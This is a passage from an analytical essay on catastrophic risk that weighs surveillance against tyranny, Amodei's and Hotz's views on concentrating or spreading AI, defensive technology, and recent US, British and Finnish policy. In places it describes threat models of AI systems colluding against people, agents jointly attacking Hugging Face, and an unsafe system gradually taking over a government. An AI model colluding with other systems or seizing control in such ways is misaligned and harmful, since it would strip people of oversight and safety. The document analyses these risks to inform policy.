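In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without knowing their colour. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He imagines, for example, that people could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal held between sheets of glass. Nobody could undo this discovery, so anyone could destroy a city from then on, and among billions of people somebody would want to.

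Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless humanity leaves its present condition. In that condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing harm, no authority can reliably stop governments, and people have every kind of motive. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of humanity, or the loss of half the world's economic output for more than ten years, which is closer to a global catastrophe than to extinction.

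If one major invention in 1,000 is a black ball, and people make 100 major inventions a century, the chance of drawing none is 90% over one century but only 37% over ten. If AI speeds up invention, the same danger arrives sooner. If only 500 major inventions remain, however, the chance of never drawing a black ball is 61%, and the danger from new inventions ends once all 500 have been made. Nobody knows whether major inventions will run out or how many of them are black balls.

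Bostrom thinks humanity could still avoid catastrophe. His two main remedies are policing good enough to stop any individual from causing one and global government strong enough to stop any state from doing so. In the most extreme version of this policing, everyone would wear a device that constantly records what they do. This might prevent an engineered plague, but it would give whoever ran the system enormous power. It may also be unnecessary, because some inventions, such as vaccines and better air filters, can reduce a danger without anyone watching the public. The hypothesis is a good reason to doubt that solving today's dangers would be enough to make humanity safe, but it gives much less support to any particular remedy.

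### What the silent sky implies

The absence of visible aliens, cited earlier as a reason to fear dangers that arrive before AI, might also be a reason to worry about the whole period. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson gave the name "Great Filter" to whatever stops nearly all planets from producing a civilization that spreads across the stars. The filter could be any step on the way, such as the origin of life, complex cells, intelligence or survival with advanced technology. Humanity has passed the first three, so the absence of aliens is bad news only if surviving with advanced technology is the hardest step.

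Bostrom said in 2008 that he hoped probes would find no life on Mars. If life had begun independently on two planets in one solar system, the early steps in life's development would look easier, and a later obstacle would look more likely.

There are several reasons not to infer much from the silence. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord, accounted for the uncertainty in each step and found a substantial chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe. If it is, no future disaster is needed to explain the empty sky. Alternatively, many civilizations may survive but stay at home. Hanson and several colleagues suggested in 2021 that civilizations spreading at close to the speed of light would reach a planet soon after their light did, so most young civilizations would see nothing until shortly before the others arrived.

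Even if a filter lay ahead, an assessor could not infer from it whether to worry about war, disease or something unknown. At most, it would be a reason to keep some probability for dangers nobody has listed.

### The case against lists of disasters

The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects much of this way of thinking. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he treats nuclear war and climate change as serious problems but objects to adding one hypothetical disaster after another. People can imagine such disasters without limit, and each one makes the total danger look worse even when there is little evidence for it. False alarms can also do harm. American fears of a Soviet lead in missiles around 1960 encouraged a nuclear build-up, although the United States was ahead. Fear of weapons that Iraq did not have helped start a war in 2003.

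Pinker also thinks that long lists of dangers make people fatalistic, because sacrifices seem pointless if the world is doomed. In a survey published in 2015, about a quarter of respondents in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia put the chance of human extinction within a century at 50% or more. The survey did not show whether lists of dangers had caused this belief, or whether people who held it did less to help. But his concern is reasonable, since few people will work on problems they think nobody can solve.

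His objection is strongest against categories that specify no mechanism, such as Ord's unforeseen dangers, which an assessor can leave out of the total. It is weaker against mirror bacteria, because scientists can explain step by step how they might cause harm. Waiting for examples before taking a danger seriously is sensible for floods, which recur, but not for an event that could happen only once.

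Pinker can also point to many failed predictions. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, but famines killed a few million. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said that if the arms race continued, some nuclear weapons were certain to go off within ten years through accident, folly or madness. None was used in war or exploded by accident. In 2017 Pinker bet Rees $400 that no act of bioterrorism or biological accident would cause a million casualties in a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. Who should win depends on whether Covid escaped from a laboratory, which nobody has settled.

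If Ehrlich and Snow had been right, most people would have survived to see it. Their failed predictions are therefore evidence that experts exaggerate, although some predictions fail because people act on them. Farmers in the 1970s were already planting new, higher-yielding varieties of wheat and rice. Failed predictions of human extinction are much weaker evidence. Nobody would survive to record a correct one, so every such prediction that people can look back on has failed, however great the danger was.

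Past survival is also weak evidence about future risk. A comment in *Estimating the probability of human extinction* notes that humans have lasted about 2,000 centuries, which suggests an extinction risk below 0.05% per century, and that civilization has lasted about 60, which suggests a collapse risk below 1.6% per century. The commenter trusted neither figure, because nobody could have asked about the risk in a world where the disaster had happened. A long record helps in estimating natural hazards, but it is almost no help with dangers that did not exist for most of that time.

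There is no track record for superhuman AI, and the one for nuclear weapons is short. The world has gone 81 years without a nuclear war since 1945. The chance of getting this far would have been 92% if the yearly chance of nuclear war were 0.1%, and 44% if it were 1%. The record therefore favours the lower rate by only about two to one, although the lower rate implies a 10% chance of nuclear war over the next century and the higher rate implies 63%.

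## Choosing measures that reduce one danger without raising another

Governments have to decide what to do during the dangerous period, even though nobody can say whether it will end. Some measures against one danger make another worse.

### The conflicts Amodei names

Amodei describes three such conflicts in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Developers need time to build AI that won't turn on people, but democracies that take that time could fall behind authoritarian states and end up under their control. A democratic government needs AI tools for defence, but it could also use them against its own citizens. AI-assisted terrorists could kill millions with a disease, but governments that overreact to this danger could create a surveillance state.

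His answer to the conflict over time is to deny China advanced chips, which he hopes will give democracies a lead. He also wants democracies to have much stronger militaries than autocracies and to help their intelligence services weaken autocracies from within. This could reduce the danger of tyranny but also give rivals a motive to attack first, and an assessor has to count that added danger against the policy.

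To protect freedom at home, Amodei would use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would ban mass surveillance of citizens and mass propaganda outright. Autonomous weapons are harder to rule out because democracies may need them. But he fears a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, whereas human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. He also doubts that existing law is enough. The American government could probably record every conversation in public places without breaking the constitution. Nobody could have sorted through so many recordings until now, but AI could do it and list everyone who seems disloyal.

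### A trade-off with numbers

Suppose a government is considering whether to monitor everyone's messages and purchases to catch people who are trying to make a pathogen. Without the programme, there is a 3% chance of an engineered pandemic that permanently ruins humanity's future, which is close to Ord's estimate, and a 1% chance of a tyranny that never ends. The programme would cut the pandemic risk to 1% but raise the tyranny risk to 2%. If the two dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding both is:

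- without the programme: 0.97 × 0.99 = 96.0%
- with the programme: 0.99 × 0.98 = 97.0%

The programme therefore helps. But if it raises the tyranny risk to 4%, the chance of avoiding both dangers falls to 0.99 × 0.96 = 95.0%, and the government would have done better not to adopt it. An official responsible only for preventing pandemics would approve the programme in both cases, because it cuts the pandemic risk by two thirds.

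| Tyranny risk with the programme | Chance of avoiding both if pandemic risk falls to 1% | If it falls only to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| 2% | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| 3% | 96.0% | 95.1% |
| 4% | 95.0% | 94.1% |

If the pandemic risk falls to 1%, the programme does more good than harm only if the tyranny risk stays below 3%. The tyranny risk is also the figure with the least evidence behind it. Forecasters can estimate the pandemic risk from outbreaks, past attacks and laboratory trials, but nobody has observed a tyranny that AI made permanent. More work on the pandemic estimate would make the calculation look more careful without settling whether the programme is a good idea.

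The assessor should use the average of the possible tyranny risks, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the programme raises the tyranny risk to only 2%, and a 10% chance that it raises it to 15%. The average is 3.3%, and the chance of avoiding both dangers is 95.7%. Although the programme would probably help, it is not worth the risk.

Both risks must also be risks of the same outcome. If the pandemic figures gave the chance of a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, and only one such pandemic in ten did permanent damage, the programme would cut existential risk from pandemics by 0.2 percentage points while adding at least one point from tyranny.

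Governments usually have options between monitoring everyone and doing nothing. Checking DNA orders means watching a few companies, and testing sewage can show that a disease is spreading in a district without showing who has it. Suppose measures like these cut the pandemic risk only to 2% but leave the tyranny risk at 1%. The chance of avoiding both is then 97.0%, as good as the monitoring programme in its favourable case, without the risk that the programme turns out badly.

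Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), by an author who works on AI safety, warns that governments have long used threats, including real ones such as Soviet spies, to justify taking away people's freedoms. But failing to prevent an attack can also lead to more surveillance. Congress greatly widened the government's surveillance powers 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and an engineered epidemic would probably produce stronger demands for surveillance. Narrow measures that prevent an attack may therefore protect freedom as well as lives.

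### Many independent AI systems

George Hotz, a programmer who founded the driver-assistance company comma.ai, gives nearly the opposite answer to Amodei's. He wants AI spread as widely as possible, so that nobody has to trust a few careful guardians. AI Productivity's *George Hotz Argues Closed-Source AI Creates a New Feudal Class System* summarises his proposals, which include many competing families of models, affordable hardware, and a right for users to inspect and change the models. He thinks that a few laboratories with most of the computing power will centralise control even if the people who run them mean well.

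Others share the idea. Naam's *Two AI Futures to Choose From* contrasts a "Singleton", one very powerful system that the most trustworthy people build first, with a "Plural" world in which almost everyone has powerful AI. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* calls for "balance of power as the foundation of safety", although Meta competes with the current leaders and would benefit if nobody dominated.

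A balance of power protects people only if the AI systems don't unite against them. Hotz (2023), in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, uses the prisoner's dilemma to argue that they couldn't. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Researchers have shown that certain simple programs can avoid this outcome by reading each other's source code and proving that they will both cooperate. Hotz is 99% sure that complex systems with limited time can't do this, and he points out that no negotiator wants to hand over their source code.

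Hotz may be right about a single game, but AI systems would deal with each other repeatedly. Companies sometimes fix prices for years without reading one another's minds, because each knows the others will retaliate if it cheats. The nearly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also cooperated, but they all ran on one company's models, so this is stronger evidence about copies of one system than about the separate families Hotz wants.

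Hotz also expected people to have plenty of time. He estimated that human brains together had 80,000 times the computing power of all machines, and that machine computing power would double every four years. Machines would then need about 16 doublings, or 64 years, to catch up. But if computing power for AI grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse use, 16 doublings take about 12 years.

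The more serious weakness in Hotz's answer is that AI systems don't have to cooperate to do harm. Amodei explains that someone who wants to seize power has to overcome everyone else, so the main worry is the strongest groups. But someone who wants to kill needs only a method that is hard to defend against, so the number of people able to try matters more. Spreading powerful AI makes a takeover harder but gives more people the means to start an epidemic. Hotz's answer therefore accepts a higher risk of disaster from individuals in exchange for a lower risk of tyranny, the reverse of the monitoring programme's trade-off.

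Having more developers also raises the chance that one of them will be careless. Pointers Gone Wild's *AI Safety in the Presence of Multiple ASI Systems* (2025) describes a scenario in which Russia builds an unsafe system and gradually lets it run much of the government. Other countries might not notice until the system controlled the state, and Russia's nuclear weapons would make intervention very dangerous. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 20 developers each have a 1% chance of losing control of a system, there is an 18% chance that at least one will. The other developers would have to contain about 95% of such failures to bring the risk back down to that of a single developer.

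Amodei gives two more reasons for doubt. AI that helps design its successors could turn a small lead into one that nobody can close, which would end the balance. Even if several powers stayed equally matched, each could use its AI to oppress its own people, much as the three superstates in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* oppress theirs.

Competition among AI developers is still valuable, because a single controller of AI would be dangerous however careful it was. If several developers competed but all had to block help with biological weapons, they would preserve much of the protection against tyranny while adding less to the danger from disease. This compromise would rule out some of what Hotz wants, because users who can freely change a model can remove its safeguards.

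### Defences that several dangers share

Food reserves, disease detection, protective equipment and communication between rivals each help with more than one danger, but a measure with a single purpose can still reduce the total risk more. Suppose engineered pandemics have a 3% chance of killing a tenth of humanity, and natural ones have a 1% chance. Vaccines against the likeliest engineered pathogens would cut the first risk by three tenths, or 0.9 percentage points. For the same money, masks and early detection would cut both risks by a quarter, or 1.0 point in total. If they cut both by only a fifth, the total would be 0.8 points, and the vaccines would be the better choice.

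#### Food reserves

The world's grain stocks usually equal about 30% of a year's consumption. In the smallest of the soot cases described earlier, the main crops yield 7% fewer calories over five years, so the stocks could cover the shortfall for about four years. In the largest case, which destroys about 90% of crop calories, they would cover it for about four months. Reserves are therefore far more useful after a regional war or a volcanic eruption than after an all-out nuclear war. They also work only if their owners share them, and China holds roughly half of the world's wheat stocks.

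The benefit of food reserves is easy to count twice. In an earlier example, catastrophic nuclear war had a 4% chance, three quarters of it from wars that reach the threshold only through hunger, and famine without war added a further 1%. Suppose a reserve prevents half of the famines of both kinds. It removes 1.5 percentage points of risk from war and 0.5 from famine without war, or 2 in total. A defence ministry that counts catastrophes by first cause could claim the 1.5 points, while an agriculture ministry that counts them by how people die could claim all 2. Adding the two claims gives 3.5 points, which counts the 1.5 points from war twice.

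People also make this mistake when they combine programmes. If masks and early detection would each stop half of all pandemics on their own, together they would stop 75%, not all of them, when their successes are independent, and fewer when they tend to stop the same outbreaks.

#### Masks, detection and hotlines

Governments tend to neglect protective equipment between emergencies. The United States gave out tens of millions of N95 masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never replaced most of them. In early 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million, while officials thought a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year. Amodei mentions "resilience markets" as a possible remedy, in which the government would promise in advance to pay an agreed price for equipment in an emergency. Suppliers could then build up stocks without fearing that officials would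 seize them.

Detection is less reliable when the people who report an outbreak suffer for it. In November 2021, South African scientists quickly reported the Omicron variant of Covid, and many countries responded by banning flights from southern Africa. The warning helped other countries, but South Africa lost tourists. A country in the same position might now wait longer before reporting, so an assessor who ignores the harm to those who report will overestimate how well detection works. Similarly, a surveillance programme that slightly reduces everyone's risk may do the most harm to a group the government already distrusts, as Chinese AI surveillance has done to the Uyghurs.

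Communication between rivals costs little and gives neither side a weapon. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. They used it during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when President Johnson explained that American planes were flying to help a damaged American ship, not to join the fighting. The planned US–China channel for AI incidents could serve the same purpose if both sides answer it.

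These shared defences mostly reduce the danger from disease, hunger and war. They do little to stop a superhuman AI system from seizing control, and nothing to remove a tyrant. An assessor who thinks most of the risk comes from AI should still devote most of the effort to AI.

### The case for defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has argued since 2023 for speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he applies this idea to a well-known scenario in which an AI system kills everyone with biological weapons. He objects that the attacker gets extraordinary new technology while humanity's defences barely improve, when AI advancing that fast should make defences far better too. He often agrees that nobody could deploy his countermeasures soon in today's world, but notes that the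 scenario assumes far greater capabilities.

This is a fair criticism of the scenario, but it doesn't show that the defenders would win. An attacker can choose when to strike, while defenders have to install air filters and detectors in millions of buildings beforehand. Amodei expects attackers in biology to keep their advantage for now. Buterin's argument is strongest for defences that people can put in place before they know what the attack will be.

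Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, gives a more general reason to develop defences early. He uses the term "recipe for ruin" for simple instructions that a small group could follow cheaply to do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today, but he expects people to discover some if science continues under present institutions. Whether a discovery is that dangerous depends partly on the defences that exist when someone makes it. A pathogen that would devastate one population may do nothing to an immune one, and missiles threaten a country less if it already has a working missile shield.

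But he also thinks there may be "dominant" recipes for ruin, which are extremely hard to defend against in any circumstances. The only protection would be to stop the research that leads to them. Mirror bacteria may be an example, if they could spread through soil and wild animals.

The main objection to favouring defence is that many technologies can be used for both defence and attack. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Nielsen gives the example of devices that connect brains to computers, which might help people resist a hostile AI system but would also create new opportunities for misuse. If AI could design viruses, this would have many good uses, but Nielsen thinks researchers would also need a new field of safety engineering to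 prevent the design of viruses that could cause pandemics.

Missile defences are meant to protect a country, but they can also threaten its enemies. A country that could stop most of an enemy's missiles might dare to attack first, because it would then have to stop only the few that survived its first strike. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore signed a treaty in 1972 that limited their missile defences.

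One way to sort technologies is by whether a country would mind its rivals having them. No government would worry about clean air in a rival's schools, but most would worry about a rival's missile shield. Vaccines are in between, since an attacker could vaccinate its own people before releasing a disease. Von Neumann's objection therefore applies to many technologies, but to some more than others, and it is best to start with the ones that no country would mind its rivals having.

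### What governments have done

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 is the clearest attempt by the United States to consider these dangers together. According to PolicyRisk, which summarises American law, the act covers severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate shifts and emerging technologies. It requires the Department of Homeland Security and the emergency agency FEMA to assess the risks. PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §823* reproduces the reporting rules, which require expert estimates of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years. The first report was due in December 2023, and further reports are due every ten years.

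The act also allows for disasters that coincide. It requires federal emergency plans to include a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe. Planners must allow for the armed forces being at war or otherwise unable to help much (PolicyRisk, *Title 6, §824*). The bill provided for a national exercise to test the plans (U.S. Senate, *Senate Report 117-254*).

RAND's 2024 assessment did not focus on probabilities, so it supplied little of the cumulative estimate that Congress had requested. Ten years is also far too long between reports on AI, given how much the technology has changed since 2024. The act requires agencies to assess and plan, but it does not require the government to bring any risk below a given level.

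The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 covers much less. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee this work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems. Such controls matter for pandemics and perhaps for war. But an auditor could find every control working at a company whose model helps a government spy on its own citizens.

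The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it morally binding. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes it as saying only that it "may make sense" to turn the commitments into law later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says it names no common auditor and sets no single testing method, so two companies could pass very different checks. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What’s In A Name* (2026), notes that voluntary commitments can still shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign, which might eventually matter in court.

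Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026. They aim to hold the first board committee meetings and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. The accord provides no penalty for missing these dates.

Some rules on AI bind companies. California requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. But binding rules may not work. The Biological Weapons Convention has bound its members since 1975, but it doesn't provide for routine inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after joining.

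Britain's National Risk Register assesses nearly 90 risks on one scale, including pandemics, attacks and power failures. Officials plan for consequences that many of these risks share, such as large numbers of casualties, which is a good way to find shared defences. But the highest category for deaths begins at just over 1,000 in Britain, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people would get the same score for deaths as one that killed ten million. The register doesn't require anyone to act, although a 2004 law requires councils and emergency services to assess local risks and prepare for them.

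Finland has gone further in paying for shared defences. It stockpiles months of grain, as well as fuel and medical supplies, and in 2020 it opened a reserve of masks while other countries were competing for new ones. The law requires shelters in large new buildings, and the country now has enough for about 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people. Building owners pay for the shelters, and an energy levy funds much of the stockpile. Finns have kept paying for decades, mostly because of the danger of war with Russia.
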